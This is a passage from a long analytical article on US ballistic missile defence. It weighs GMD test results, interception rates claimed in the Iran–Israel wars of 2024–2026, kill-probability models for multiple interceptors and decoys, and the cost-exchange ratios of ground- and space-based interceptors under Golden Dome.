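She also considers the film's attack unrealistically easy to stop, because it consists of one missile with no decoys.

### What the Pentagon's own testers conclude

DOT&E avoids giving a percentage, but says in its latest assessment that GMD has shown it can defend the country against "a small number of ballistic missile threats employing simple countermeasures", provided that all the system's sensors are available. This is more favourable than the critics' view, but narrow. It covers missiles with ranges above 3,000 km, many of which are slower than ICBMs, and leaves out large attacks and sophisticated decoys.

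The office also warns that adversaries are developing missiles faster than the agency can produce realistic targets and computer models of them. In December 2024 the office rejected the agency's test plan because there were too few resources for future flight tests. The agency has since begun revising its approach so that it can test more often.

In 2003, before the Pentagon had put any interceptors in silos, one of its under-secretaries predicted that their effectiveness would be "in the 90 percent range". The Pentagon's *2014 Report to Congress on the Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)* said that a quantitative assessment was not yet possible and that the interceptors' reliability was low.

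The Navy has even less evidence that its SM-3 IIA interceptor works against ICBMs. The only hit came in November 2020, in a test that Congress had ordered, according to Shephard Media's *MDA completes ‘first of a kind’ ICBM missile defence test*. The destroyer USS John Finn had to move to a better position, and the interceptor had to change course more than in any previous test. One success shows that such an intercept is possible but gives little indication of how often it would work. The same type of interceptor had failed an important test in January 2018.

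The combined test record of all the American systems, which supporters prefer to cite, is a poor guide to defence against ICBMs. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* lists 107 attempts since 2001 to destroy a target by collision, of which 88 (82 per cent) succeeded. Fewer than 20 of those attempts involved GMD, and most of the rest involved THAAD, Patriot or Aegis interceptors designed for shorter-range missiles.

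### Patriot's early failures

Combat is more realistic than a test, but its results are often harder to establish. Patriot, an American system designed to shoot down aircraft, seemed to succeed when the Army used it against Iraqi missiles in 1991. A committee of the House of Representatives later found "little evidence" that it had hit more than a few of them, and had doubts even about those.

The United States later supplied Saudi Arabia with a newer version. In November 2017, Houthi forces in Yemen fired a missile with a range of about 1,000 km at Riyadh's airport. Saudi Arabia launched five interceptors, but the evidence suggests that the warhead flew over its defences and exploded at the airport. One engagement can't establish an interception rate, but this one is another reason not to measure success by the number of interceptors fired.

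### Six figures for one night in April 2024

Iran attacked Israel on 13 April 2024 with drones, cruise missiles and about 120 ballistic missiles. An Israeli military spokesman said the defenders had intercepted 99 per cent of them. In *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, Fetter and Wright (2025) used news reports and records of where missiles landed to work out a more useful number.

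| Rate | Source | What it measures | Out of what total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Israeli military | Drones and missiles intercepted | More than 300 launched |
| 97% | Fetter and Wright | Drones and ballistic missiles that failed or were intercepted | About 330 launched |
| 92% | Calculated from the American Physical Society's figures | Ballistic missiles that did not hit their targets | About 120 launched |
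| 80–87% | Fetter and Wright | Ballistic missiles intercepted | 50–70 that threatened Israel |
| 60–80% | American Physical Society | Ballistic missiles intercepted | About 60 that kept flying |
| 55–60% | Fetter and Wright | Chance that a single interceptor hits | Each interceptor, if the defenders fired two per missile |

The highest figures count slow drones, which fighter aircraft shot down, and missiles that broke down by themselves as successes for the defence. American officials said about half of the ballistic missiles failed. The society's estimate is lower than Fetter and Wright's mainly because it allows for perhaps ten more warheads that nobody counted because they landed too far from their targets. The last row is illustrative because neither government has said how many interceptors it fired.

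Israel's Arrow interceptors stopped most of the ballistic missiles in the attack, with help from SM-3s on American ships. Matthew Kroenig, a member of a congressional commission on nuclear strategy, credited Iron Dome with Israel's success, but Iron Dome's smaller interceptors can't stop ballistic missiles. President Trump also cited the attack when he announced his own missile shield.

### A better attack in October 2024

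On 1 October Iran attacked again, using only ballistic missiles. American and Iranian officials said it fired about 200, while Israel counted just over 180. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* suggests that the other 20 or so failed before Israeli radars could detect them. Videos of 45 or 46 launches show four failures, which also implies a failure rate of about 10 per cent. Iran used more of its newer, solid-fuelled missiles this time.

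More of these missiles got through. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* counts 44 or 45 impacts, about a quarter of the missiles Israel detected. Thirty-two were at one airbase, Nevatim. Fetter and Wright think the defenders may have let many of these fall to save interceptors for cities, because the base was isolated and hard to damage. They therefore looked at the Tel Aviv area, where the defenders had every reason to fire. At least nine or ten of 50 to 65 missiles landed there, so the interception rate was no higher than 80 to 86 per cent. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* repeated their work and found only slight differences.

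Researchers at the Foreign Policy Research Institute instead think that Iran fired more missiles at Nevatim than the defenders could engage at once, leaving them no time to reload. If so, a larger and better-coordinated attack had already begun to overwhelm the defence, whereas Fetter and Wright's explanation implies that it worked about as well as it had in April. Both explanations could be partly true, and only the Israeli and American militaries know which missiles their crews tried to stop.

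### Twelve days in June 2025

The next war began with Israeli air strikes on Iran and lasted twelve days. The Israeli military reported interception rates of 90 to 95 per cent during the fighting but afterwards put the overall rate at 86 per cent, according to Ynetnews' *This is how Iran penetrated Israel's air defenses during the war*. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist also gave the rate as 86 per cent, and reported that Iran had fired about 550 missiles.

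Other counts that seem to support a rate of about 90 per cent measure something other than interceptions. *Missile and Interceptor Cost Estimates During the U.S.-Israel-Iran War* (2025), from JINSA, a Washington group that supports close military ties with Israel, lists 574 missiles launched and roughly 57 hits on populated areas, so about 90 per cent did not hit a populated area. Some of those missiles presumably broke down, and the defenders may have let others fall on empty land.

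The United States had sent two THAAD missile-defence batteries to Israel, and Israeli air strikes also helped produce these results. Israel said it destroyed 120 mobile launchers within days, and it blocked the entrances to underground missile bases. As a result, Iran never fired as many missiles at once as it had the previous October. A similar campaign against Russian missiles would require attacking hundreds of silos and mobile launchers in a nuclear-armed country and finding its submarines.

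### Cluster warheads and damaged radars in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with thousands of missiles and drones. In March, Lappin reported the Israeli military's interception rate of 92 per cent for more than 400 missiles fired at Israel (*Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles*). Federico Borsari, a defence analyst, warned that Israel had released only fragmentary data (*How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?*, The New Arab).

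By May the total had reached 650 medium-range missiles, and the Times of Israel put the interception rate at almost 90 per cent. Ralph Savelsberg, a missile defence specialist at the Netherlands Defence Academy, discusses these figures in Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran’s missiles, two months into the war* (2026). He reports that at least 16 missiles with single warheads and about 50 with cluster warheads got through. Together these are about 10 per cent of the 650, which is consistent with the newspaper's figure.

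A cluster warhead splits into dozens of small bombs. Most missiles release them at an altitude of 1 to 2 km, but Iran's seem to have released them much higher, scattering bombs across areas 11 to 13 km long in two attacks on Tel Aviv. Interceptors had to hit the missile before it released the bombs. After that, the shorter-range defences faced dozens of targets and couldn't stop them all. The bombs killed ten people in total. MIRVs present the same difficulty but would be far deadlier.

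Iran also attacked the defenders' radars. It hit a large early-warning radar in Qatar and at least one THAAD radar in Jordan, and satellite images suggest it hit others in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Savelsberg thinks the defenders could cope with losing one radar, but after such losses would have struggled to handle attacks as concentrated as those of 2024 and 2025. In 2026, Iran stopped firing large salvos after the first two days.

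Iran's other neighbours faced mostly drones and shorter-range missiles. The United Arab Emirates and Kuwait reported stopping 80 to 90 per cent of what Iran sent. Park notes in the CSIS analysis *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that the United States had not verified these figures. Park finds them consistent with the rates Ukraine achieves against Russia when it has enough air defence systems. Ukraine's overall rates include drones, so they don't show how often it stops ballistic missiles.

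### Running out of interceptors

Those interception rates required large numbers of interceptors. During the twelve days of fighting in June 2025, the United States used more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s, according to news reports cited in CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute estimates that the United States used about a quarter of all the THAAD interceptors it had bought since 2010, and between a quarter and a third of its SM-3 stock. Israel also used many of its own interceptors but has not disclosed the number.

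The 2026 war used up more interceptors. The next table gives CSIS's estimates from April, as reported by Small Wars Journal (2026) for Patriot and by the Libertarian Institute's *US Used Over Half of Its Advanced Missile Interceptors During Iran War* (2026) for the other types. The Libertarian Institute's article seems to report the upper ends of CSIS's ranges.

| American interceptor | Stock before the war | Used by April 2026 | Share used |
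|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | 45–61% |
| THAAD | 360 | Up to 290 | Up to 81% |
| SM-3 | 410 | Up to 250 | Up to 61% |
| SM-6 | 1,160 | Up to 370 | Up to 32% |

In July CSIS estimated that the Patriot stock had fallen by about 65 per cent since the war began, which would leave about 800 interceptors, according to ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026). The THAAD estimates are harder to reconcile. The Payne Institute's *US Burned Through Up to 80% of THAAD Missiles in Iran War* (2026) repeats the estimate of up to 80 per cent used, which would leave about 70 interceptors, while Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, puts the remaining stock at about 250. New deliveries might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

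Some Gulf states may be in a worse position. The Jerusalem Post reported that JINSA estimated during the war that Bahrain may have used 87 per cent of its Patriot interceptors, and the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait about 75 per cent each. A new Patriot interceptor takes about three and a half years to arrive.

A defender that is short of interceptors may fire fewer at each missile, or let through more of the missiles that seem unlikely to do much damage. So the interception rate from the first weeks of a war may not last. Israel believes Iran still has about 1,000 medium-range missiles, and Savelsberg doubts that the defenders could handle these as well as the first 650 with the interceptors they have left.

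A full nuclear attack would be over much sooner, and GMD could fire all 44 of its interceptors within minutes. But the shortage also affects plans to strengthen GMD with THAAD and SM-3 interceptors, because American forces and allies overseas need them too.

### What carries over to ICBMs

Supporters of Golden Dome see these wars as proof of what missile defence can do. Collins, testifying to the Senate for the Missile Defense Agency, said that Aegis and THAAD had performed "exceptionally well" in defending Israel. Payne (2025), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that favours strong nuclear forces and missile defences, goes further. He argues from the roughly 90 per cent success rate of June 2025 that layered defences could prevent Russia, China and North Korea from coercing the United States, and even reduce the military effect of a large nuclear attack.

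The wars confirmed that interceptors can destroy ballistic missile warheads by colliding with them in combat as well as in tests, and some did so above the atmosphere. Most critics no longer dispute this. Grego agrees that reliably hitting a warhead in space is hard, but says it isn't the hardest part of the problem.

An ICBM warhead is still a harder target than the Iranian missiles, because it travels at more than 7 km per second, compared with about 3 km per second for them. GMD's interceptors are also at least twice as fast as an Arrow-3 or the SM-3s used in 2024. In a head-on approach, the warhead and interceptor would close at about 14 km per second, roughly twice as fast as in the fighting over Israel. A kill vehicle that detected its target at the same distance would have only half as long to steer towards it. The two ICBM-range GMD tests and the single Aegis test suggest that engineers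 can overcome this difficulty, at least under good conditions.

Decoys are a much bigger obstacle to Payne's argument. Fetter and Wright found that the Iranian missiles of 2024 carried no countermeasures. The interceptors that worked in space still had to distinguish each warhead from its used booster, which shows some ability to discriminate, but a used booster is much easier to identify than a good decoy. Patriot, David's Sling and Arrow-2 intercept within the atmosphere, where light decoys are far less useful, so their successes offer little evidence on this point. The wars therefore give good reason to believe that a kill vehicle can hit the object it selects, but little reason to think it would pick out the warhead among good decoys.

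Israel is also much easier to cover than the United States, which is about 470 times larger. Israel's populated area is about the size of Delaware, and two or three Arrow-2 sites can protect everyone who lives there.

John Rood, a former Pentagon official quoted by the Washington Examiner, argued that critics had said even 99 per cent effectiveness would not be enough, yet the few missiles that reached Israel in the attack of April 2024 did not destabilise the situation. He is right about conventional missiles. In 2026 at least 66 got through and killed 24 people, nearly all of whom were outside bomb shelters. Fetter and Wright estimate that a single Hiroshima-sized weapon above Tel Aviv would kill about 100,000 people, so an interception rate that is good enough against conventional missiles could be disastrous against nuclear ones.

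Critics of missile defence have stronger evidence from these wars about how attackers adapt. In two years Iran learned to concentrate its missiles on fewer targets, scatter bombs before the last layer of defence could reach them, and attack radars. Russia and China have more money, better missiles and decades of preparation, so they should be able to do at least as well. Supporters can fairly reply that interception rates stayed at around 80 to 90 per cent despite these changes, although Israeli and American air strikes made the later attacks less concentrated.

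Peters (2026), an advocate of missile defence, calls American missile defence "second to none" in *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, but concedes that GMD may no longer be enough against even a country such as North Korea. Neither the tests nor the wars provide a reliable interception rate for nuclear-armed ICBMs with good decoys.

The United States could learn more by testing GMD against several ICBM-range targets at once, with unfamiliar decoys and without telling the crew the launch time in advance. Such a test would probably cost more than the usual $200 million to $300 million, but even twice that would be less than 3 per cent of the money Congress approved for missile defence in July 2025.

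## How many warheads get through, and how many are too many

GMD has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests, which suggests that a single interceptor has about a 0.55 chance of destroying a simple target. That figure may not hold in a war, but it is a starting point for estimating how many warheads would get through. That number also depends on how many interceptors the defender fires at each warhead and whether the interceptors tend to miss together. How many warheads are too many depends on what the defence is for.

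### If every shot is independent

*A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) sets out the standard method. If an interceptor's single-shot kill probability is p, it misses with probability 1 − p, which is 0.45 here. If misses are independent, two interceptors both miss with probability 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, and four all miss with probability 0.45⁴, or about 0.041. The defender needs only one hit, so four interceptors destroy the warhead with probability 1 − 0.041 = 0.959. For n interceptors, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

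At four interceptors per target, GMD's 44 interceptors can engage 11 warheads if there are no decoys. The probability of stopping all 11 is 0.959¹¹, or about 63 per cent. For w warheads, it is [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]ʷ. The average number of warheads that get through is 11 × 0.041, or 0.45. In 100 such attacks, no warhead would get through in about 63, one would in about 30, and two or more would in about seven.

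So a defence with a 96 per cent chance of stopping each warhead still lets at least one through in more than a third of attacks. In 2017 President Trump said American interceptors could destroy a missile "97 percent of the time". Grego (2017), in *No, Missile Defense Will Not Work 97% of the Time*, replied that tests by then supported a rate of 40 to 50 per cent for each interceptor. At that rate, even with four interceptors fired at each missile, at least one warhead would have a 28 to 50 per cent chance of getting through in an attack by five missiles. If the defence stopped each missile 95 per cent of the time, the chance would still be about one in four, according to Scientific American's *We Can't Count on Missile Defense to Defeat Incoming Nukes*.

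The results are very sensitive to p. This table keeps the 11 warheads and 44 interceptors and changes only the single-shot kill probability.

| Single-shot kill probability | Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 68% | 3.5 | 2% |
| 0.40 | 87% | 1.4 | 22% |
| 0.55 | 96% | 0.45 | 63% |
| 0.70 | 99.2% | 0.09 | 91% |
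| 0.85 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 99% |

Engineers in the 1990s hoped for 0.80 to 0.85, which Wilkening thought might be realistic against single warheads without countermeasures. But he put Patriot's figure in the 1991 war at 0.09 to 0.25 or lower. Early claims were that Patriot had stopped 96 per cent of Iraq's missiles.

Each extra interceptor fired at a warhead helps less than the one before. A fifth interceptor reduces the chance of a leak from 4.1 to 1.8 per cent, but GMD could then engage only eight warheads. Wilkening considers four a reasonable upper limit, partly because the radars have to track every interceptor and partly because a kill vehicle might mistake an earlier one for its target. In testimony quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, Aldridge, the Pentagon official who predicted a 90 per cent success rate in 2003, told senators that the way to achieve it was to fire more than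 one interceptor, for example two. Two interceptors achieve that rate only if p is at least 0.68, and at 0.55 they achieve 80 per cent.

### When the shots miss together

GMD's interceptors have already shared one serious flaw. After a failed test in 2010, engineers found that vibration from the kill vehicle's own thrusters could disturb its guidance. By then dozens of interceptors were in their silos, and finding and fixing the problem cost nearly $2 billion, Scientific American reports.

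Suppose a shared flaw makes all the interceptors miss together a tenth of the time, while each interceptor's overall chance of hitting remains 0.55. The interceptors must then hit 61 per cent of the time when the flaw is absent. On average 1.3 of the 11 warheads get through, about three times as many as before. Testing one interceptor at a time would not reveal the difference, because 55 per cent of the tests would still succeed. GMD has fired two interceptors at one target only once, so its record gives almost no information about how often they fail together.

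If the flaw affects the whole attack at once, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 63 to 70 per cent. The interceptors do better than before nine times out of ten, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all 11 warheads arrive. A defender who looked only at the chance of stopping every warhead would think this system was better.

A shared failure can also affect one warhead at a time, for example when the sensors mistake it for a decoy and nobody fires at it. If each warhead has a one in ten chance of this happening, the average number that get through is still 1.3, but the chance of stopping all 11 falls to 24 per cent. Extra interceptors can't fix this. Wilkening calculates that for an 80 per cent chance of stopping all ten warheads in an attack, the system has to track and correctly identify each one about 98 per cent of the time, even if the interceptors never miss.

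### Decoys and bigger attacks

If one missile releases a single warhead and ten convincing decoys, GMD must engage 11 objects and uses all 44 interceptors. It still destroys the warhead 96 per cent of the time, but it has no interceptors left for a second missile.

Operators who expected more missiles could fire fewer interceptors at each object. Against two such missiles, they could fire two interceptors at each of the 22 objects and would stop both warheads 64 per cent of the time. Against four, they would have one interceptor per object. On average 1.8 of the four warheads would get through, and they would stop all four 9 per cent of the time.

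An attack with 100 warheads and no decoys would also exhaust the system. If GMD fires four interceptors at each warhead, it engages 11 and destroys between 10 and 11 on average. It never fires at the other 89, which all get through. If the operators instead fire one interceptor at each of 44 warheads, they destroy about 24 and let 76 through. Spreading the shots more than doubles the number of warheads destroyed, so a defender trying to reduce the total number of explosions should do that. But it gives no particular city a good chance of escaping, so a defender trying to save Washington should concentrate its interceptors.

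### Looking before firing again

The defender can do much better with the same interceptors by using the shoot-look-shoot method, which saves the second round for warheads that survive the first. In the original example, the operators could fire two interceptors at each of the 11 warheads. On average about two warheads would survive, and the remaining 22 interceptors could be divided between them. If the operators had reliable information about which warheads survived, and the shots were independent, the average number of warheads getting through would fall from 0.45 to about 0.02, and the chance of stopping all 11 would rise from 63 to about 98 per cent.

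Waiting to see whether the first interceptor hits leaves less time for the second to fly, so each site can protect a smaller area. Wilkening estimates that the continental United States would need four to nine sites instead of one. An attacker could aim everything at the area one site protects, so every site would need enough interceptors for the whole attack. He concluded that for a small national defence, waiting had no clear advantage over firing all the interceptors at once. The National Research Council later argued for waiting, but it assumed better interceptors and sensors.

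Decoys also reduce the benefit. Any decoy that survives the first round looks like a surviving warhead, so the defence fires more interceptors at it in the second. If the defence has misclassified the real warhead as a decoy, looking again may not correct the error.

### Adding layers

A layered defence attacks missiles at several points in their flight, usually with different interceptors. If the layers fail independently, multiplying their leakage rates gives the share of warheads that gets through all of them. In one of Wilkening's examples, each of two layers stops 97 per cent of the warheads that reach it. The share that gets through both is 0.03 × 0.03, or about one in 1,100, so the defence has roughly a 90 per cent chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of 100.

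That result depends on the layers sharing almost no weaknesses. If each warhead has a 1% chance of deceiving both layers for the same reason, the chance of stopping all 100 falls to about a third.

Soofer argues that layers also reduce the number of interceptors needed. In his example, 100 missiles attack and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. A single layer that fires three interceptors at each missile uses 300 and lets about one missile through. With three layers, the defender fires 100 interceptors, then 20 at the missiles that survive, then four at those that remain. About one missile still gets through, but the defender uses only 124 interceptors. If each interceptor had a 55 per cent chance of hitting, three layers would use about 165 interceptors and let nine missiles through.

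Most of this saving comes from checking which warheads survived before firing again, and the defender also needs interceptors in the right places. Four interceptors are enough for the last layer only if they are near the four places where the surviving warheads are heading.

In Wilkening's calculations for Japan, with THAAD interceptors based at four sites, stopping 100 missiles takes 400 interceptors if the attacker spreads its missiles evenly among the sites. If the attacker concentrates them on one site at a time but has only enough launchers to fire a tenth of them each day, the defender needs 520. By the same formula, an attacker who could launch all 100 at once would force the defender to keep 400 interceptors at every site, or 1,600 in all. Soofer acknowledges that his example is simplified and that the real gain might be only 10 or 20 per cent.

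His argument for using different kinds of layers is stronger. GMD alone, he says, is too vulnerable to the failure of one type of rocket motor, one type of seeker or a couple of radars. But the SM-3 IIA, one of the layers he recommends, intercepts in space like GMD, so the American Physical Society expects the same decoys to work against both. Like GMD, it would also depend on distant radars to protect a large area.

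### What counts as success

Critics often judge missile defence by whether it would stop every warhead. Supporters sometimes object that nobody expects this, but President Trump promised in May 2025 that Golden Dome's success rate would be "very close to 100 percent", according to 404 Media's *Scientists Explain Why Trump's $175 Billion Golden Dome Is a Fantasy*. Other supporters have more modest aims. One speaker at a 2026 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing said Golden Dome would "save lives and limit damage" if deterrence failed. According to Asia Times, Kari Bingen of CSIS also argues that its purpose is to limit damage and complicate an enemy's plans.

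*Golden Dome Golden Scam* (2026), a report by the anti-nuclear campaign group Back from the Brink, examines whether Golden Dome could limit the damage in a full war. It assumes that Russia aims all its deployed warheads at American cities and that Golden Dome stops 80 per cent of them. More than 300 would still arrive. According to Medill, a news service run by Northwestern University's journalism school, Russia would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 132 population centres, which are home to 75 million people in total.

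The kill-probability formula gives almost the same result if Russia aims 13 warheads at each centre, or 1,716 in all. At an interception rate of 80 per cent, the chance that the defence stops all 13 is 0.8¹³, or about 5 per cent. The table below repeats the calculation for other rates, assuming that every warhead works and that the defence has enough interceptors to engage them all.

| Share of warheads intercepted | Warheads that get through | Centres hit at least once, out of 132 |
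|---|---|---|
| None | 1,716 | 132 |
| 50% | 858 | 132 |
| 80% | 343 | 125 |
| 90% | 172 | 98 |
| 95% | 86 | 64 |
| 99% | 17 | 16 |

Both sides can find support here. A 99 per cent defence would let 17 warheads through, which could kill millions of people. It would also spare 116 population centres a direct hit, which hardly seems worthless, though some of them might still suffer from fallout. In *The Golden Dome Proposal*, Lamb (2026) estimates that a single 10-kiloton ground-level explosion would contaminate 8,000 square kilometres.

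The benefit is much smaller at lower interception rates. A defence that stopped half the warheads would prevent 858 explosions, but all 132 centres would almost certainly still be hit. Fewer explosions in each place would probably leave more survivors, particularly in the suburbs, but every large city would still be devastated. If Russia aimed only two warheads at each centre, the same defence would spare about 33 centres. An attacker that also wanted to hit silos and bases would have fewer warheads for cities, so the table probably understates the value of a mediocre defence in a real war.

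A defence of missile silos can meet a much lower standard. If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 400 silos, and either would destroy the missile inside, a defence that stops half the warheads saves about 100 missiles. At the 90 per cent rate that Payne takes from the fighting over Israel, it would save 324. In both cases the defence must engage all 800 warheads, about 18 times as many as GMD could engage with one interceptor per warhead.

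The example with 11 warheads illustrates Soofer's argument that uncertainty deters. The attacker faces a 63 per cent chance that none of the warheads will get through, which could be enough to deter a leader who needs a small strike to succeed. But the American president would face a 37 per cent chance of losing at least one city. Scientific American says that a president would need a defence proven to be highly effective before ignoring an enemy's threats. Grego adds that misplaced faith in the defence could lead a president to take risks that provoke an attack the defence can't stop.

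Scientific American also doubts that uncertainty adds much to deterrence, because American submarines already guarantee retaliation. It argues that North Korea and even China have too few accurate missiles to attack American nuclear forces effectively, and would aim at cities instead. The argument about China was stronger in 2019, before its new silo fields were discovered. The overall argument also doesn't apply to an accidental launch, where even a poor defence is worth having.

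Against North Korea, the two sides apply nearly the same standard. Soofer wants high confidence of "nearly perfect denial", because a desperate leader might aim at cities and might not fear retaliation. The Pentagon's formal requirement in the 1990s was slightly looser, at 95 per cent confidence of destroying 95 per cent of an attack, with four interceptors for each target. Wilkening calculates that a defence meeting this requirement would have about a two-thirds chance of stopping all of 20 warheads. If each interceptor has a 0.55 chance of destroying its target, GMD comes close to those odds against 11 warheads, but only if the attacker uses no decoys and the interceptors share no flaw.

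## What it costs each side to answer the other

GMD has a fair chance of stopping 11 simple warheads, but the attacker can build a twelfth. Whether the defence keeps its value depends largely on which side can add more at lower cost. Analysts measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender must spend to cancel one more unit of offence, divided by what that unit costs the attacker. At a ratio of four, the defender pays $4 to cancel each $1 of new offence. The ratio counts only the marginal cost, which is the price of the next missile or interceptor, and leaves out money already spent on research.

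### Nitze's test

Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, made the ratio part of American policy in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. Time reported that he set two conditions for SDI. The defences had to be "survivable", because weak ones would invite a first strike against them, and "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defences had to be cheaper than adding missiles to overcome them. Nitze said that if the new technologies failed these tests, "we are not about to deploy them".

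*A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) describes how Nitze widened the second condition a year later to include the cost of countermeasures. A defence therefore has to cost less than the attacker's cheapest countermeasure, even if that is a balloon decoy.

Nitze was mainly concerned with incentives. If defence is cheaper, the rival has no reason to build more missiles, but if it is more expensive, the rival can restore its threat for less than the defender spent. Soviet officials were already saying that SDI would force them to build up their ICBMs, according to a note by Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Some supporters of SDI suspected that Nitze had designed his test so that he could trade the programme away, and Costlow thinks they had some grounds for this. Nitze later wrote that American technology couldn't meet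 the test at the time.

### The price of four interceptors

The price usually given for a GMD interceptor is $70 million, but Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) estimates more than $90 million, or well over $400 million including development. Independent assessments cited in the Arms Control Association's *New ICBM Interceptor to Cost $18 Billion* put the newest version at $90 million to $100 million. At $90 million each, the four interceptors that GMD's operators would fire at one object cost $360 million.

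Russia, China and North Korea don't publish reliable prices for their ICBMs. The table below assumes that a missile costs the same as one interceptor, since both are large rockets with several stages.

| What the attacker adds | Objects to engage | Interceptors needed | Cost to the defender | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missile with one warhead | 1 | 4 | $360 million | 4 |
| A missile with six warheads | 6 | 24 | $2.2 billion | 24 |
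| A missile with one warhead and ten convincing decoys | 11 | 44 | $4 billion | 44 |

The assumption probably favours the defence. In CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, Wes Rumbaugh calculates that American defensive missiles cost roughly twice as much as offensive ones, mainly because they need more speed and better guidance. He was writing about the much smaller missiles used in the Red Sea, but if the same were true of ICBMs, every ratio in the table would double.

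If an existing missile has room for another warhead, the attacker pays only for the warhead, and perhaps not even that if it has one in storage. Decoys are cheaper still. The ten in the last row use up $3.6 billion of interceptors, and would weigh a kilogram in total at the weight Bethe and colleagues gave for a balloon. Britain's experience with Chevaline suggests that the first good decoy can be very expensive, but the cost ratio depends on the price of each additional one.

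If half the shots hit, firing in two rounds would need an average of 2.5 interceptors per object, which would lower the cost to $225 million.

Published prices for the Next Generation Interceptor vary even more than those for the current one. According to Inside Defense, the Pentagon's cost-assessment office estimated in 2021 that the whole programme would cost $17.7 billion for 21 interceptors, or about $840 million each. Bloomberg reported a unit cost of $498 million, though TWZ's *Does Spending Nearly $18B On A Few Dozen New ICBM Interceptors* found the basis for that figure unclear. The figure matches the estimated $15.4 billion for development and fielding, divided among the 21 interceptors and ten more for testing.

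Both figures are useful for deciding whether to start the programme, but they are too high for a cost-exchange ratio because they include development costs. The United States pays that $13.1 billion once, however many interceptors it buys. Fielding the 21 interceptors costs $2.3 billion, or about $110 million each.

At that price, the new interceptor could pass Nitze's test against the simplest attack. If each one carried, say, six kill vehicles and could send them at separate objects, four kill vehicles would cost about $73 million, less than the $90 million assumed for a missile with one warhead. If the missile also carried ten convincing decoys, the defender would need 44 kill vehicles, at a cost of about $800 million, or about nine times what the attacker spends. Kill vehicles that share a rocket also fail together if the rocket does, so four of them are worth less than four separate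 interceptors.

### Ten missiles and 7,800 satellites

The ratio is far worse in orbit, where most interceptors are out of range at any given moment. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (May 2026) estimates that carrying out President Trump's executive order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, $743 billion of that, a little over 60 per cent, would pay for 7,800 space-based interceptors. They could engage ten ICBMs launched together, with two shots at each.

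The satellites would have to orbit so low that air drag would bring them down after about five years. The United States would need to replace nearly 1,600 a year and would use about 30,000 over the two decades, at an average cost of $22 million each.

Dividing $743 billion by ten gives an average of about $74 billion for each attacking missile. Each additional missile would add a similar amount to the defender's cost, because the constellation has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of missiles launched together. An eleventh missile would require about 780 more satellites in orbit, or 3,000 over 20 years, at a cost of $66 billion. If the missile costs $90 million, the defender would spend more than 700 times as much as the attacker. The attacker also has to maintain its missile for those 20 years, but even if that raised its total cost to $1 billion, the defender would still spend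 66 times as much.

This comparison slightly overstates the defender's disadvantage. The defender needs the extra satellites only if the attacker launches all 11 missiles at about the same time from the same region. The constellation also covers every country within its band of latitudes, so the United States wouldn't have to buy another one for each small opponent.

*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) makes assumptions much more favourable to the defence. It prices each interceptor at $1.3 million before launch costs, the lowest in a range of estimates that goes above $110 million. By comparison, one of GMD's kill vehicles cost about $60 million in today's money. The paper also requires only one interceptor to be in range of each missile, which leaves no backup if that interceptor misses.

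The table gives their results for interceptors that reach 4 km per second and wait 30 seconds before firing. The last column adds the replacement of a fifth of the constellation each year for 20 years, then divides the total by the number of missiles.

| Attack | Missiles | Interceptors in orbit | Initial cost | Cost per missile over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian Sarmats from one silo field | 34 | 2,646 | $11.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
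| Chinese missiles from one silo field | 110 | 27,319 | $118 billion | $5.3 billion |
| North Korean missiles that burn for 100 seconds | 4 | 5,646 | $24.3 billion | $30 billion |

The Sarmat, a large liquid-fuelled ICBM, appears cheap to stop partly because its engines burn for a long time. Lair and colleagues also count interceptions up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, when the missile may already have released most of its warheads.

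The missile in the last row is included to show how much burn time matters. North Korea is not known to have one like it. Richard Garwin calculated in 1990 that a missile with a 100-second burn need be only 5 per cent heavier than an ordinary one. An attacker replacing old missiles could therefore multiply the defender's costs without adding any missiles to its force.

Garwin was answering the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, who had concluded that interceptors in orbit would be cost-effective at the margin. They assumed that a Soviet SS-18 would take about 600 seconds to finish releasing its warheads. Russia later used the missile's first two stages to launch satellites. Lair and colleagues calculate from the satellite launcher's specifications that the engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. The defender would have to strike within about 360 seconds of launch, before most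 of the warheads had separated.

Interceptors in orbit also do badly on Nitze's other condition, that a defence must be able to survive. A 1990 study by Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found that small ground-launched missiles would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over the undefended interceptors they shot down. The anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive than those in the study. But CBO's average cost per satellite is $22 million, so any weapon that reliably hits and costs less than that still favours the attacker.

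### What cheaper launches would change

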